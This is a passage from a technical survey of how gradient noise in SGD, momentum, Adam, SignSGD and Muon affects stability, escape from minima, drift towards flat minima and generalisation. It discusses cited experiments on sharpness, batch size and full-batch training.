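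Momentum makes the noise in any single step much smaller. *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives the covariance of this noise as C(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is C/19 for β = 0.9. But successive steps share most of their noise, which raises the variance over a long run by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β) and exactly cancels the reduction. Momentum therefore accumulates as much noise as SGD with the same η.

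Papers can seem to disagree about how momentum affects noise because they scale the step differently. Many implementations use m = βm + g instead of the averaging form m = βm + (1 − β)g, and at the same η this makes every step 1/(1 − β) times as long. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) uses a form without the factor 1 − β and finds that the variance of the weights grows as 1/(1 − β), which is the effect of a larger learning rate, η/(1 − β). *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) uses the averaging form and finds that momentum does not reduce the noise in any regime, because the learning rate sets the noise floor.

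The equivalence with a larger learning rate breaks down in steep directions. In the averaging form, the exact variance that Liu and colleagues found for a quadratic bowl becomes

V = ηc/(h(2 − ηh(1 − β)/(1 + β)))

For small ηh, the variance is the SDE's ηc/(2h) at any β. At ηh = 1.9, SGD's variance is 20 times the SDE's value, but with β = 0.9 it is only 1.05 times that value. Momentum with this β is also stable up to ηh = 38, compared with 2 for SGD. These figures assume constant noise, and noise that grows away from the minimum can destabilise momentum at a smaller ηh.

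*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) proved that SGD with and without momentum track each other at small learning rates, even over the long times in which weights drift along a valley. Momentum also has little effect on barrier crossing. In *Adaptive Inertia*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that, at a matched learning rate, momentum changes the factor in front of the exponential in the escape time but not the exponent. For β = 0.9, η = 0.01 and a downward curvature of 1 at the saddle, escape takes 9% longer than without momentum.

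### What Adam's division does

Adam keeps a second running average, of the squared gradient:

q(k) = β₂ q(k−1) + (1 − β₂) g(k)²

w(k+1) = w(k) − η m(k)/(√q(k) + ε)

The squares, roots and divisions apply to each weight separately, and ε prevents division by zero. The β in m is now called β₁. Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Near a minimum the noise is much larger than the mean gradient, so q for each weight is close to the variance of that weight's noise. After dividing by √q, the noise in every weight therefore has a variance of about 1. If C is diagonal, the rescaled noise is nearly isotropic.

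In the two-weight regression with η = 0.01 and B = 10, the noise variances are 1 and 0.01, so Adam divides by 1 and 0.1. The table ignores the small correction for finite steps.

| Quantity | SGD, steep | SGD, shallow | Adam, steep | Adam, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the noise that η multiplies | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Pull towards the minimum per step | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Long-run variance V of the weight | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

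Adam's effective learning rate is η/√c, so the SDE's formula for V becomes

V = (η/√c) · c/(2h) = η√c/(2h)

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* gives the same result in matrix form. If the noise variance c is proportional to the curvature h, the variance V of the weights under Adam is proportional to 1/√h. With the same noise, SGD would give equal V in all directions, while isotropic noise would make V proportional to 1/h, so Adam falls between the two.

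This depends on the steep directions lining up with individual weights. If the bowl is rotated by 45 degrees, both weights have noise variance 0.505. Adam then divides both gradients by 0.71, which makes it SGD with a learning rate of 0.014, and the noise variance is still 100 times larger in the steep direction than in the shallow one. The escape experiments of Zhu and colleagues showed that the steep directions of real networks combine many weights, so Adam probably preserves more of the link between curvature and noise than the diagonal example suggests.

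### SDEs and the square-root scaling rule

Malladi and colleagues derived SDEs for Adam and RMSprop, which is Adam without momentum, in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. They start from a loss with a constant slope ḡ and noise of standard deviation σ much larger than ḡ. Each step then moves a weight by ηḡ/σ on average, with variance η², so after k steps the average movement is kηḡ/σ and the variance is kη².

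Multiplying the batch size by κ divides σ by √κ. To keep both quantities the same, η has to be multiplied by √κ and the number of steps divided by κ, which leaves the number of epochs unchanged. SGD would need η multiplied by κ, but Adam needs a smaller increase because its division already makes up for part of the change in noise. The full rule also multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ and divides ε by √κ.

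One Adam step corresponds to a time of η² in these SDEs, compared with η for SGD. The proof requires the noise to dominate the mean gradient, and Malladi and colleagues show that no SDE approximation exists when the mean gradient dominates instead. They raised the batch size from 256 to 8,192 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points. In larger experiments, the gap was at most 1.5 points for image models and 0.5 in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) for language models.

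The rule only works until β₁ reaches zero. Starting from β₁ = 0.9, this happens when the batch is ten times larger. Increasing the batch by a factor of 32 would require a starting β₁ of at least 0.969.

Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues object that these SDEs are accurate mainly near minima. Their own SDEs keep the squared mean gradient in q and count one step as time η. Their scaling rule also differs from that of Malladi and colleagues. When the batch size is multiplied by four, both rules double η, but Malladi and colleagues multiply 1 − β₁ by four, so a β₁ of 0.9 becomes 0.6. Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues double 1 − β₁, so β₁ becomes 0.8, and they also double the weight decay.

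The rules differ partly because Malladi and colleagues keep the whole SDE fixed, while the other rule keeps a bound on the final loss and the relative speeds of m, q and the weights. Tests on a language model with 160 million weights suggested that the second rule might work better in practice. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of rules that depends on how the momentum factors scale with η. One end of the family matches the square-root rule, and the other keeps the squared mean gradient.

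### Stronger noise slows adaptive methods

Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues also analysed SignSGD, which moves every weight by η in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Adam reduces to it when β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero. Its behaviour depends on the ratio of slope to noise:

- If the slope exceeds about 2.1 standard deviations of the noise, at least 98% of batches agree on its sign, and the weight moves at a constant speed.
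- If the slope is below about 1.4 standard deviations, the average step is roughly η√(2/π) times the slope divided by σ.
- In between, they prove only upper and lower bounds on the speed.

Noise therefore slows SignSGD near a minimum, whereas for SGD it affects only the random part of the motion. However, the final excess loss is roughly proportional to σ for SignSGD and Adam, compared with σ² for SGD, so cutting the batch size from 1,000 to 10 multiplies it by about 10 for SignSGD and Adam and by 100 for SGD. With heavy-tailed noise of infinite variance, SGD diverges, but the factor √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 in SignSGD's average step falls only to 0.71.

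AdamW is Adam with a weight decay λ that bypasses the division. Its long-run variance is

V = η√c/(2(h + λ√c))

which never exceeds η/(2λ), however strong the noise. Noise weakens the pull of the gradient but not that of the decay. The analysis places the minimum at zero, however, so the decay pulls the weights towards it. With a minimum elsewhere, strong noise would let the decay drag the weights away from the minimum.

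### Barrier crossing under Adam

The formula for V also gives the temperature in Kramers' formula, which for Adam is η√c/2 instead of ηc/2. Xie, Wang and colleagues assume C = H/B, so the exponent in Adam's escape time is

(2√B ΔL/η) · (s/√h_a + (1 − s)/√h_b)

with ΔL, s, h_a and h_b as in the formula for SGD, which has h_a and h_b without the square roots. Suppose again that the exponent is 10 when both curvatures are 1, and s = ½. If the minimum becomes ten times sharper, SGD's exponent falls to 5.5 and Adam's to 6.6. SGD then escapes about 90 times sooner and Adam about 30 times sooner. They conclude that Adam is worse at selecting flat minima.

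The analysis uses an idealised Adam that divides by the square root of the full matrix C, which works for steep directions in any orientation. Actual Adam uses only the diagonal.

The comparison also leaves out the factor in front of the exponential. For SGD, that factor does not depend on the other curvatures at the minimum, but for Adam it contains their product raised to the power −¼. If a minimum is ten times sharper in 100 other directions, Adam escapes it 10²⁵ times sooner, while SGD's escape time does not change. Adam's preference for flat minima is therefore weaker than SGD's when sharpness means the curvature along the escape path, but it can be stronger when sharpness means the product of the curvatures.

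Xie, Wang and colleagues tested the exponent on the Styblinski–Tang function, making its minima k times sharper by the same rescaling as in the tests of SGD. The logarithm of Adam's escape time was proportional to 1/√k, compared with 1/k for momentum SGD. But the rescaling is again equivalent to changing the learning rate, this time by a factor of √k, because Adam's steps do not depend on the scale of the gradient. The test therefore confirms how the escape time depends on η, but does not show a link between noise and curvature.

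They also designed an optimiser, Adai, that adapts the momentum of each weight instead of its step size. Weights with small gradients get more momentum, and the long-run noise stays the same as in SGD. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalues of H were smaller with Adai than with SGD or Adam. Adai's test error was 4.7%, against 5.0% for momentum SGD and 6.5% for Adam.

AdamW rescales the noise just as Adam does, but it reached 5.1% in the same comparison. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, it closed about three quarters of the gap between Adam and momentum SGD. Much of Adam's disadvantage in these experiments therefore came from how it handles weight decay, which the escape formula does not include.

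### A heavy-tailed account of escape

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from a different noise model. They assume heavy-tailed noise, so the weights leave a valley in one large jump. The escape time then depends on the distance to the valley's edge, not the height of the barrier. In this model, a flat minimum is one whose valley has a large volume.

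The simulations used three one-dimensional valleys with barriers between 0.85 and 0.99 high, whose nearer edges lay about 0.003, 0.043 and 0.075 from the minimum. In 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, 100%, 66% and 10% escaped, respectively.

Zhou and colleagues argue that Adam escapes more slowly than SGD because averaging the gradients removes extreme values and dividing each coordinate by its typical gradient size removes the anisotropy that helps SGD. Momentum SGD also averages its gradients, so only the division separates it from Adam.

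Zhou and colleagues' argument about the division contains an error. The set of jumps y that stay inside the valley has the form yᵀAy < r, where A combines H with the size of the noise. The volume of this set is proportional to 1/√det A, but they treat it as proportional to det A. They also assume that SGD's noise is small in most directions, which makes det A small. With the correct formula, more jumps then stay inside the valley, so their argument would imply that SGD escapes more slowly than Adam.

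The heavy-tailed model is doubtful for the reasons given earlier. These measurements follow the set-up of Şimşekli and colleagues, so the objection to pooling the noise of different weights probably applies to them too.

### Drift towards a different kind of flatness

Adam also drifts along valleys of minima. In the two-weight valley with loss ½h(u)v² and label noise, the noise variance is σ²h. Under Adam, the average of v² is ησ/(2√h), so the push along the valley is

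−½h′(u) · ησ/(2√h) = −(ησ/2) · (slope of √h)

Adam thus moves u towards smaller √h, at a speed that also depends on how it rescales the updates to u. With one steep direction, the flattest point is the same for Adam as for SGD. With several, Adam's sum of √h and SGD's sum of h can rank points differently.

In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li, Wen and Lyu proved the general result for label noise. SGD lowers the trace of H, while Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of H's diagonal entries. Suppose one point has diagonal entries 9 and 0.01 and another has 3 and 3. The second has the smaller trace (6 against 9.01), but the first has the smaller sum of roots (3.1 against 3.5). Adam can therefore end up at a point where curvature is high for a few weights if it is low for the others. Changing β₁ does not affect this, in line with the results for momentum SGD.

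The effect on the solution depends on the problem. Li, Wen and Lyu trained the regression model with squared weights on a problem with 10,000 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. As they added examples, Adam's test loss dropped sharply to nearly zero at about 420, while SGD's fell more gradually. This difference arises because the sum of roots in this model corresponds to the sum of √|wⱼ| over the coefficients, which favours zeros more strongly than the sum of |wⱼ| does.

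In matrix factorisation, where a linear network must recover a simple matrix from a few measurements, the order was reversed. Adam ended with a larger trace of H, a smaller sum of roots and a higher test loss than SGD. The Hessian is not diagonal there, so its diagonal entries are a poor guide to its eigenvalues.

The proof covers about 1/η² steps, but it requires 1 − β₂ to shrink in proportion to η² and leaves out weight decay. The result also depends on the noise. Li, Wen and Lyu contrast it with earlier work by Cattaneo and colleagues, who argued that full-batch Adam, which has no minibatch noise, is biased towards sharper points when β₁ is smaller than β₂, as it is by default.

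In both the barrier and valley results, the basic mechanism is that dividing by √c replaces h with √h. The results lead to different conclusions about Adam because one is based on curvature along an escape path and the other on a sum over individual weights.

### Muon and matrix-shaped steps

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It computes the momentum average m of that matrix's gradients, finds the singular value decomposition m = UΛVᵀ, and steps along UVᵀ. This sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so the step is equally strong in all directions in which the averaged gradient acts.

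Unlike Adam's rescaling, this operation does not depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the layer's inputs or outputs rotates the step in the same way. For a square matrix of full rank, every row and column of the step has length 1 in any such rotated basis, which evens out noise that is stronger in some rows or columns. Individual entries can still differ in size. For example, if the noise affects only the diagonal of the matrix, so does the step.

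*Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (Xiaohui Xie, 2026) studies Muon near a minimum. When the gradient noise is isotropic, Gaussian and much larger than the mean gradient, Muon's average step is an ordinary gradient step with a rescaled learning rate, but its steps are noisier than those of SGD with that learning rate.

For a single weight, Muon is SignSGD. Its step of ±1 has variance 1, while the matched linear step has variance 2/π, so the ratio of the two is π/2 ≈ 1.57. For large square matrices, the ratio is 1.39. Momentum brings the ratio closer to 1 because the nonlinear part of the noise changes faster from step to step than the linear part, so more of it cancels. With β = 0.95 and 64 × 64 matrices, the long-run ratio is 1.08.

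In a quadratic model, this excess raises the final loss at every stable learning rate. Xie suggests switching from Muon to momentum SGD once noise dominates, but has not tested this in full training runs. The constants hold for isotropic noise, so they don't show how Muon affects noise aligned with curvature. Measurements on a frozen transformer's gradients confirm only that some excess also occurs with real, anisotropic noise.

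According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) splits the change in loss from one step into a gain from the slope and a penalty from the curvature. Muon and Adam have similar gains, but Muon's penalty is smaller because its steps point in less curved directions, not because they are shorter. The penalty depends on the whole step, including its average part, so it does not measure the noise.

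With Adam and RMSprop, the largest curvature after rescaling typically settles near a threshold set by η. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) found no such plateau for Muon. It suggests that this is because the eigenvalues of Muon's rescaling do not line up with the directions of its steps, but does not test this explanation. Until someone explains the difference, we can't assume that the stability limits on sharpness for SGD and Adam apply to Muon.

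## Does the preference for flat minima improve performance on new data?

The usual argument for gradient noise is that it steers SGD towards flatter minima, that networks at flatter minima make fewer errors on new data, and that noise is therefore the reason SGD works so well. Stability limits, escape times and valley drift bear only on the first claim. Noise could lead SGD to flat minima without affecting test error, and it could also lower test error for reasons unrelated to flatness.

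### The large-batch gap

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving, once with 256 examples per batch and once with a tenth of the training data per batch. Training accuracy was always above 98%, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with the large batches. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a small box around the final weights, and found the large-batch minima 9 to 220 times sharper.

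One explanation is that the loss on new data has nearly the same shape as the training loss but is slightly shifted. If the shift is δ, the test loss at the training minimum is higher by about ½δᵀHδ, which is larger in a sharp minimum.

This assumes that the shift does not depend on the curvature, but in linear regression it does. With N training examples, the fitted weight in a direction with curvature h has variance σ²/(Nh) around the true weight. In the two-weight regression with N = 10,000, this variance is 0.00001 in the steep direction and 0.001 in the shallow one. Both directions add the same 0.00005 to the test loss, because the data determine the weight more precisely in the steep direction.

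The comparison changed the number of steps as well as the noise. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 5,000 images gives 10 steps per pass through the data, while a batch of 256 gives 195. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argued that the gap in performance on new data comes largely from the smaller number of steps, and that large-batch training can close it by running for longer.

### The same function at any sharpness

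Dinh et al. (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the sharpness of a minimum can change while the function the network computes stays the same. Take a network with one hidden ReLU unit and two positive weights, f(x) = w₂·max(w₁x, 0). Its output depends on the weights only through their product w₁w₂, so multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged. With a single training example x = 1, y = 1 and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum. The Hessian there has one nonzero eigenvalue, w₁² + w₂², which varies among these minima.

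| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for x = 3 | Largest eigenvalue of H |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 3 | 100.01 |
| (100, 0.01) | 3 | 10,000.0001 |

Because there is only one nonzero eigenvalue, the trace and the Frobenius norm give the same numbers. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has other weights that compute the same function but have an arbitrarily large top Hessian eigenvalue.

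Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help either. In the example, the strip where w₁w₂ is within 0.01 of 1 gets narrower as w₁ grows, but its total area is infinite, so every minimum on the curve would count as infinitely flat.

The objection shows that sharpness alone cannot explain test error, but sharpness could still predict the error of the networks that training actually produces. For example, gradient descent with η = 0.1 cannot stay at (10, 0.1), because it is stable only up to a curvature of 20. With label noise, valley drift would move SGD from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), lowering the trace of H from 100 to 2 without making the network's predictions any better or worse.

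One response is adaptive sharpness, which is measured by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size. This amounts to multiplying each Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the example, all four entries become 1 at every minimum, so the largest eigenvalue is always 2.

### Sharpness and test error in modern networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of any two models has the higher error and −1 if it has the lower.

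- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet (a large set of photographs), with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- They examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not identify the best models. On altered test sets, such as sketches, the flatter models did worse.
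- For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one set of unusual test sentences, the errors of these copies ranged from 45% to 95%.

They also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter models had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they first normalised the size of the network's outputs. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68.

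Larger learning rates did produce flatter networks, which could explain the mixed results. A large learning rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, so flatness and accuracy rise together. In fine-tuning, a large learning rate damages useful features from pretraining, so the flatter models do worse on unfamiliar data. The correlation that Keskar and colleagues found therefore holds for small convolutional networks but not for these transformers.

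The right measure of sharpness also depends on the data. Consider a regression in which each coefficient is the product of two weights of equal size, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. With the sparse coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), H has a trace of 2 and a largest eigenvalue of 2. With the dense coefficients (½, ½, ½, ½), the trace is 4 and the largest eigenvalue is 1. A preference for a small trace therefore helps if few inputs matter, and a preference for a small top eigenvalue helps if they all matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that no measure of sharpness predicts performance for every data distribution.

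Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that the link between flatness and performance on new data depends on the setting in two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, flatness provably implies good performance. In others, some of the flattest networks perform badly, and sharpness-minimising algorithms sometimes find those and sometimes find networks that perform well. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, report that weight decay, data augmentation and SAM often led to sharper minima and better test performance. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) instead proposes a new measure of sharpness that correlates strongly with test performance.

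### Flat networks that memorise

Grokking allows a more direct test, because it separates memorising the training examples from learning the rule behind them. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) found that pushing a network towards sharper solutions delayed the improvement on new data, but pushing it towards flatter ones brought little benefit. It concluded that flatness, measured relative to the size of the weights, is potentially necessary for this improvement.

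Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113. SAM alone produced much flatter networks, but they only memorised the training data. Networks trained with weight decay alone learned the rule for addition. Adding SAM to weight decay brought the transition from memorising to learning the rule up to four times sooner when measured in epochs, or about twice as soon when measured in computation.

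Harwani also built two ReLU networks by hand that fit the same training data. The inputs are lists of d values of +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. One network memorises the data, with one hidden unit for each training example, and outputs zero for all other inputs. The other has one unit for each pattern of the first few values and is right on every input. In both networks, each training input switches on exactly one unit, with the same activation r, and the squared length of the output gradient is r² + (d + 1)/r². The trace of H is the average of these squared lengths, so it is the same for both networks. The memorising network needs more units and therefore larger total weights, so weight decay favours the other one.

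The memorising network is the flatter of the two when measured by the largest eigenvalue, because its examples use different units and their curvatures don't add together. With d = 20, r = 1 and 1,000 examples, its largest eigenvalue is 0.022, compared with about 1 for a network with one unit for each pattern of the first two values. This also weakens Harwani's explanation of the speed-up, that SAM makes the memorising solution unstable, because at the same r any step size that did so would make the better solution unstable too.

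### Separating noise from the learning rate

Many experiments on noise change the learning rate or the batch size, and each of these changes something else as well.

| Comparison | What changes besides the noise |
|---|---|
| Different η | Length of each step, and the stability limit 2/η |
| Different B, same number of epochs | Number of steps |
| Different B, same number of steps | Number of passes through the data |
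| Extra zero-mean noise, same η, B and number of steps | Nothing in the average step at a given point |
| Same total noise variance, different shape | Nothing in the average step at a given point |
| Noise replaced by a penalty on the loss | The random motion disappears, but its average effect can remain |

Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with momentum for 9,765 steps at every batch size, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The table adds the number of passes through the training data and the ratio η/B, where η is the learning rate corrected for momentum.

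| Batch size | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Passes through the data | η/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5% | 0.232 | 50 | 0.016 |
| 2,048 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 400 | 0.0039 |
| 8,192 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 1,600 | 0.0005 |
| 16,384 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 3,200 | 0.0020 |
| 32,768 | 89.9% | 0.039 | 6,400 | 0.0010 |

The networks trained with the largest batches fitted the training data better than the one with B = 2,048 but did worse on new data. Too few steps cannot explain this. Too many passes cannot explain it either, at least for B = 16,384, where shorter runs did not improve test accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that noise helps. But the strength of the noise is not the whole explanation, because η/B was four times larger at B = 16,384 than at B = 8,192, yet accuracy was 2.1 points lower.

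In another experiment they fixed B at 64 and increased the number of epochs 128-fold. The learning rate that minimised training loss fell 16-fold, while the one that maximised test accuracy only halved. They interpret this as evidence of an optimal noise level early in training. Because they varied η with B fixed, the result could equally reflect an optimal step length.

Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, avoided this problem by strengthening the noise while keeping the learning rate and batch size fixed. On real datasets, large-batch training with stronger noise did better than small-batch training. The label-noise experiments of HaoChen and colleagues and the noise-replacement experiments of Zhu and colleagues also changed the noise without changing the learning rate.

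Noise could still improve test accuracy simply by changing how well the network fits the training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD*, controlled for this by adding artificial noise of equal total variance but different shapes to SGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the training curves of a four-layer network were almost the same for each shape. Noise shaped by the gradient covariance gave a gap between training and test error closer to that of plain SGD than isotropic noise did. This is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, though only for one small network.

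### Bounds that contain the noise covariance

Some theorems use the noise along the training path to bound how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. A network cannot overfit a particular example if it is hard to tell from its final weights whether that example was in the training set. Noise makes an example's influence hard to detect when the example shifts a step along some direction by much less than the noise in that direction.

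Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked which noise gives the smallest bound at a fixed total variance. For Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, each step contributes an amount proportional to Tr(Σ⁻¹S), which is the sum over directions of the variance of single-example gradients divided by the variance of the noise. Noise therefore lowers the bound most in directions where single-example gradients vary most. For a fixed trace of Σ, the sum is smallest when Σ is proportional to the square root of S. In the two-weight regression, where S has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal, the best noise has variances in the ratio 10 to 1, instead of the 100 to 1 ratio in S.

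They take this as support for SGD's own noise, since the best covariance has the same eigenvectors as S. But the bound doesn't favour SGD's noise over isotropic noise. With a total variance of 10.1, the sum is 2.0 for both Σ = S and isotropic Σ, and 1.2 for the best shape. The first two sums are equal for any S with no zero eigenvalues. The bound is lowest for a shape halfway between them, so the evidence for SGD's noise over isotropic noise comes from the experiment.

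*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) also includes flatness in its bound. SGD doesn't add Gaussian noise to the weights, so the proof analyses a hypothetical version that does. Adding more noise shrinks the part of the bound that depends on the variance of the gradients along the path, but increases the part that depends on how much the loss changes around the final weights. In a flat region, the second part grows only slightly, so the proof can use more noise. *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (2022) derives bounds from the trace of the noise covariance and from how well the covariance of batch gradients matches that of the whole population.

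These bounds show that small gradient variance and flatness are enough for good performance under their assumptions. They don't show that a sharper network does worse, because a network can perform much better than its bound. For example, the rescaling used by Dinh and colleagues worsens any bound that uses unscaled curvature but leaves the test error the same.

### Full-batch training can match SGD

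If full-batch training can match SGD, noise is not necessary for good performance. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step, changing the training procedure in stages.

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, B = 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
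| Full batch, more steps and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty is the average squared gradient of fixed blocks of images, with the coefficient η/4 that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for SGD with shuffled epochs. Adding the same penalty to SGD hardly helped, which fits the idea that SGD already has the penalty's effect.

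About nine-tenths of the 20-point gap closed before the penalty was added, so most of it came from too few steps and unstable training. Gradient noise might explain the last two points, which the penalty recovers without randomness. But the penalty includes the trace of the noise covariance C for that block size, so it still moves the network towards weights where the examples' gradients agree. The result separates the drift that noise causes from the random motion, and shows that this network can reach the same accuracy without the random motion.

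The full-batch runs still used random image augmentation. To remove this last source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues generated a fixed set of ten augmented versions of each image before training. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. SGD that visited the same batches in the same order every epoch reached 95.25%. Adding noise to the full-batch gradient didn't raise accuracy to SGD's level, and additive noise lowered it to 61%.

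### Training on each example once

Developers often train large language models on each piece of text only once. Every batch is then new data, so the average loss on the next batch is the test loss and the network has no fixed training set to overfit.

*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared training on repeated data with training on fresh data, using a ResNet-18 on five million synthetic images, a larger convolutional network on ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2-small on web text. With repeated data, large batches lowered the loss faster at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower test loss. With fresh data, the larger batch had the lower loss at every step, and small batches were useful only because each step took less computation.

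Vyas and colleagues also increased the batch size partway through single-pass runs. The loss quickly dropped and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, apart from a shift in time. If the noisy run had reached a different kind of solution, its curve would have stayed different. They call the shared route the "golden path". Their theorem supports it only for a quadratic loss with constant isotropic noise. This setting has no changing curvature, which drives drift along valleys, so the evidence for real networks is experimental.

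When the training loss is the test loss, drift along the floor of a valley in the loss could not help much, because the test loss is the same everywhere on the floor. Fluctuations around the floor add less loss at flatter points, but lowering the learning rate at the end of training removes most of that added loss anyway.

Later work on language models also suggests that noise is mainly a drawback. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) began with small batches and increased their size during training. Once the learning rate had fallen to zero, the loss was 0.005 lower than with small batches throughout, and training had taken 43% fewer steps. Using a large batch throughout took 75% fewer steps but gave the highest loss. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026), Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues increased the batch size as the weights moved away from their starting point.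 On models with up to a billion weights, this gave a lower validation loss than either small or large batches for the same amount of text, and took less than a tenth as many steps as small batches.

Curvature still affects how far developers can increase the batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) copied a language model partway through training with Muon and continued training the copy with a larger batch and a correspondingly larger learning rate. This raised the loss, mostly in the steepest directions, but the effect disappeared once the learning rate decayed near the end of training. Here the steep directions affect how efficiently training lowers the loss, rather than which of several equally good solutions it reaches.

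Flatness may matter after pretraining, even when it doesn't change the pretraining loss. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) cites findings that sharper language models lose more accuracy when their weights are rounded to lower precision, and forget more during later training. Rounding acts like a small random change to every weight, which raises the loss near a minimum in proportion to the trace of H.

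Their theory also predicts that Adam's best settings depend on the batch size. β₂ should be much closer to 1 than β₁ is when batches are small, as in the usual defaults, but close to β₁ when batches are large. Results from small language models trained on repeated data and from a larger single-pass run matched the direction of these predictions.

The evidence on how the learning rate affects sharpness at scale is thin. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links learning rate decay during pretraining to rising sharpness and more forgetting. It tested the link on SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights, by continuing pretraining for 2,000 steps with either a constant or a decaying learning rate. Sharpness fell slightly in both runs, along almost the same curve. The paper suggests that the run was too short and that a change of training data may have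 disturbed it. Even this test took more than 50 hours on four GPUs.
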